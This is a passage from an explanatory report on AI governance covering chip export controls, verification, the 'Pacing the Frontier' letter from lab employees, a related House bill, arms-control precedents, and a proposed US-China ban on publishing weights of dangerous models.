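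The chip dispute affects every design described above. The United States limits chip exports to slow China's progress, while Belfield's proposal would use access to chips as the reward for joining. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States could replace some of its bans with conditions. China would then have something to gain from accepting inspections.

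### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

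The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, which helps explain why people who disagree about the danger could sign it. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said that at some point the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that without groundwork, governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to do it by much worse means.

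A cynic could reply that companies give up nothing by signing and that it will always be more profitable to slow down later. One test of their sincerity is whether they let outsiders try verification equipment in their data centers, which they could do before there is a treaty. Representative Whitesides and a Republican colleague, Pat Harrigan, responded with a bill that would direct CAISI to track how much AI research the companies' own models are doing. Officials would need that information to know when to slow down, but the tracking would cover only American developers.

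### Earlier arms agreements

Past treaties give some support to both sceptics and supporters. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites regularly in the 1980s without finding the weapons program at its undeclared ones. Hidden data centers would present the same problem, and they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect.

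The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles worked better. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian violation. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and because the treaty banned a whole class of them, finding even one proved a violation.

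Political will can also appear quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate. Network taps and secure chips take longer to develop and test, which is a good reason to fund them now, even for someone who doubts that a treaty will ever come.

The United States and China could begin with an agreement that is much easier to check, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that passes agreed tests for hacking or weapons. Each side could download the other's releases and run the tests itself, without inspectors or sensors. Violations would almost certainly be detected, so even a moderate penalty would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. Published weights could not be recalled, but a company that expected its own government to punish it would have a reason to run the tests before release. Both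 countries would benefit, because criminals can use a published model against either.

China would give up more because its companies lead in open-weight models, and it might ask for chips in return. The ban wouldn't cover secret or military models, or stop anyone from training a more dangerous model and keeping it private.
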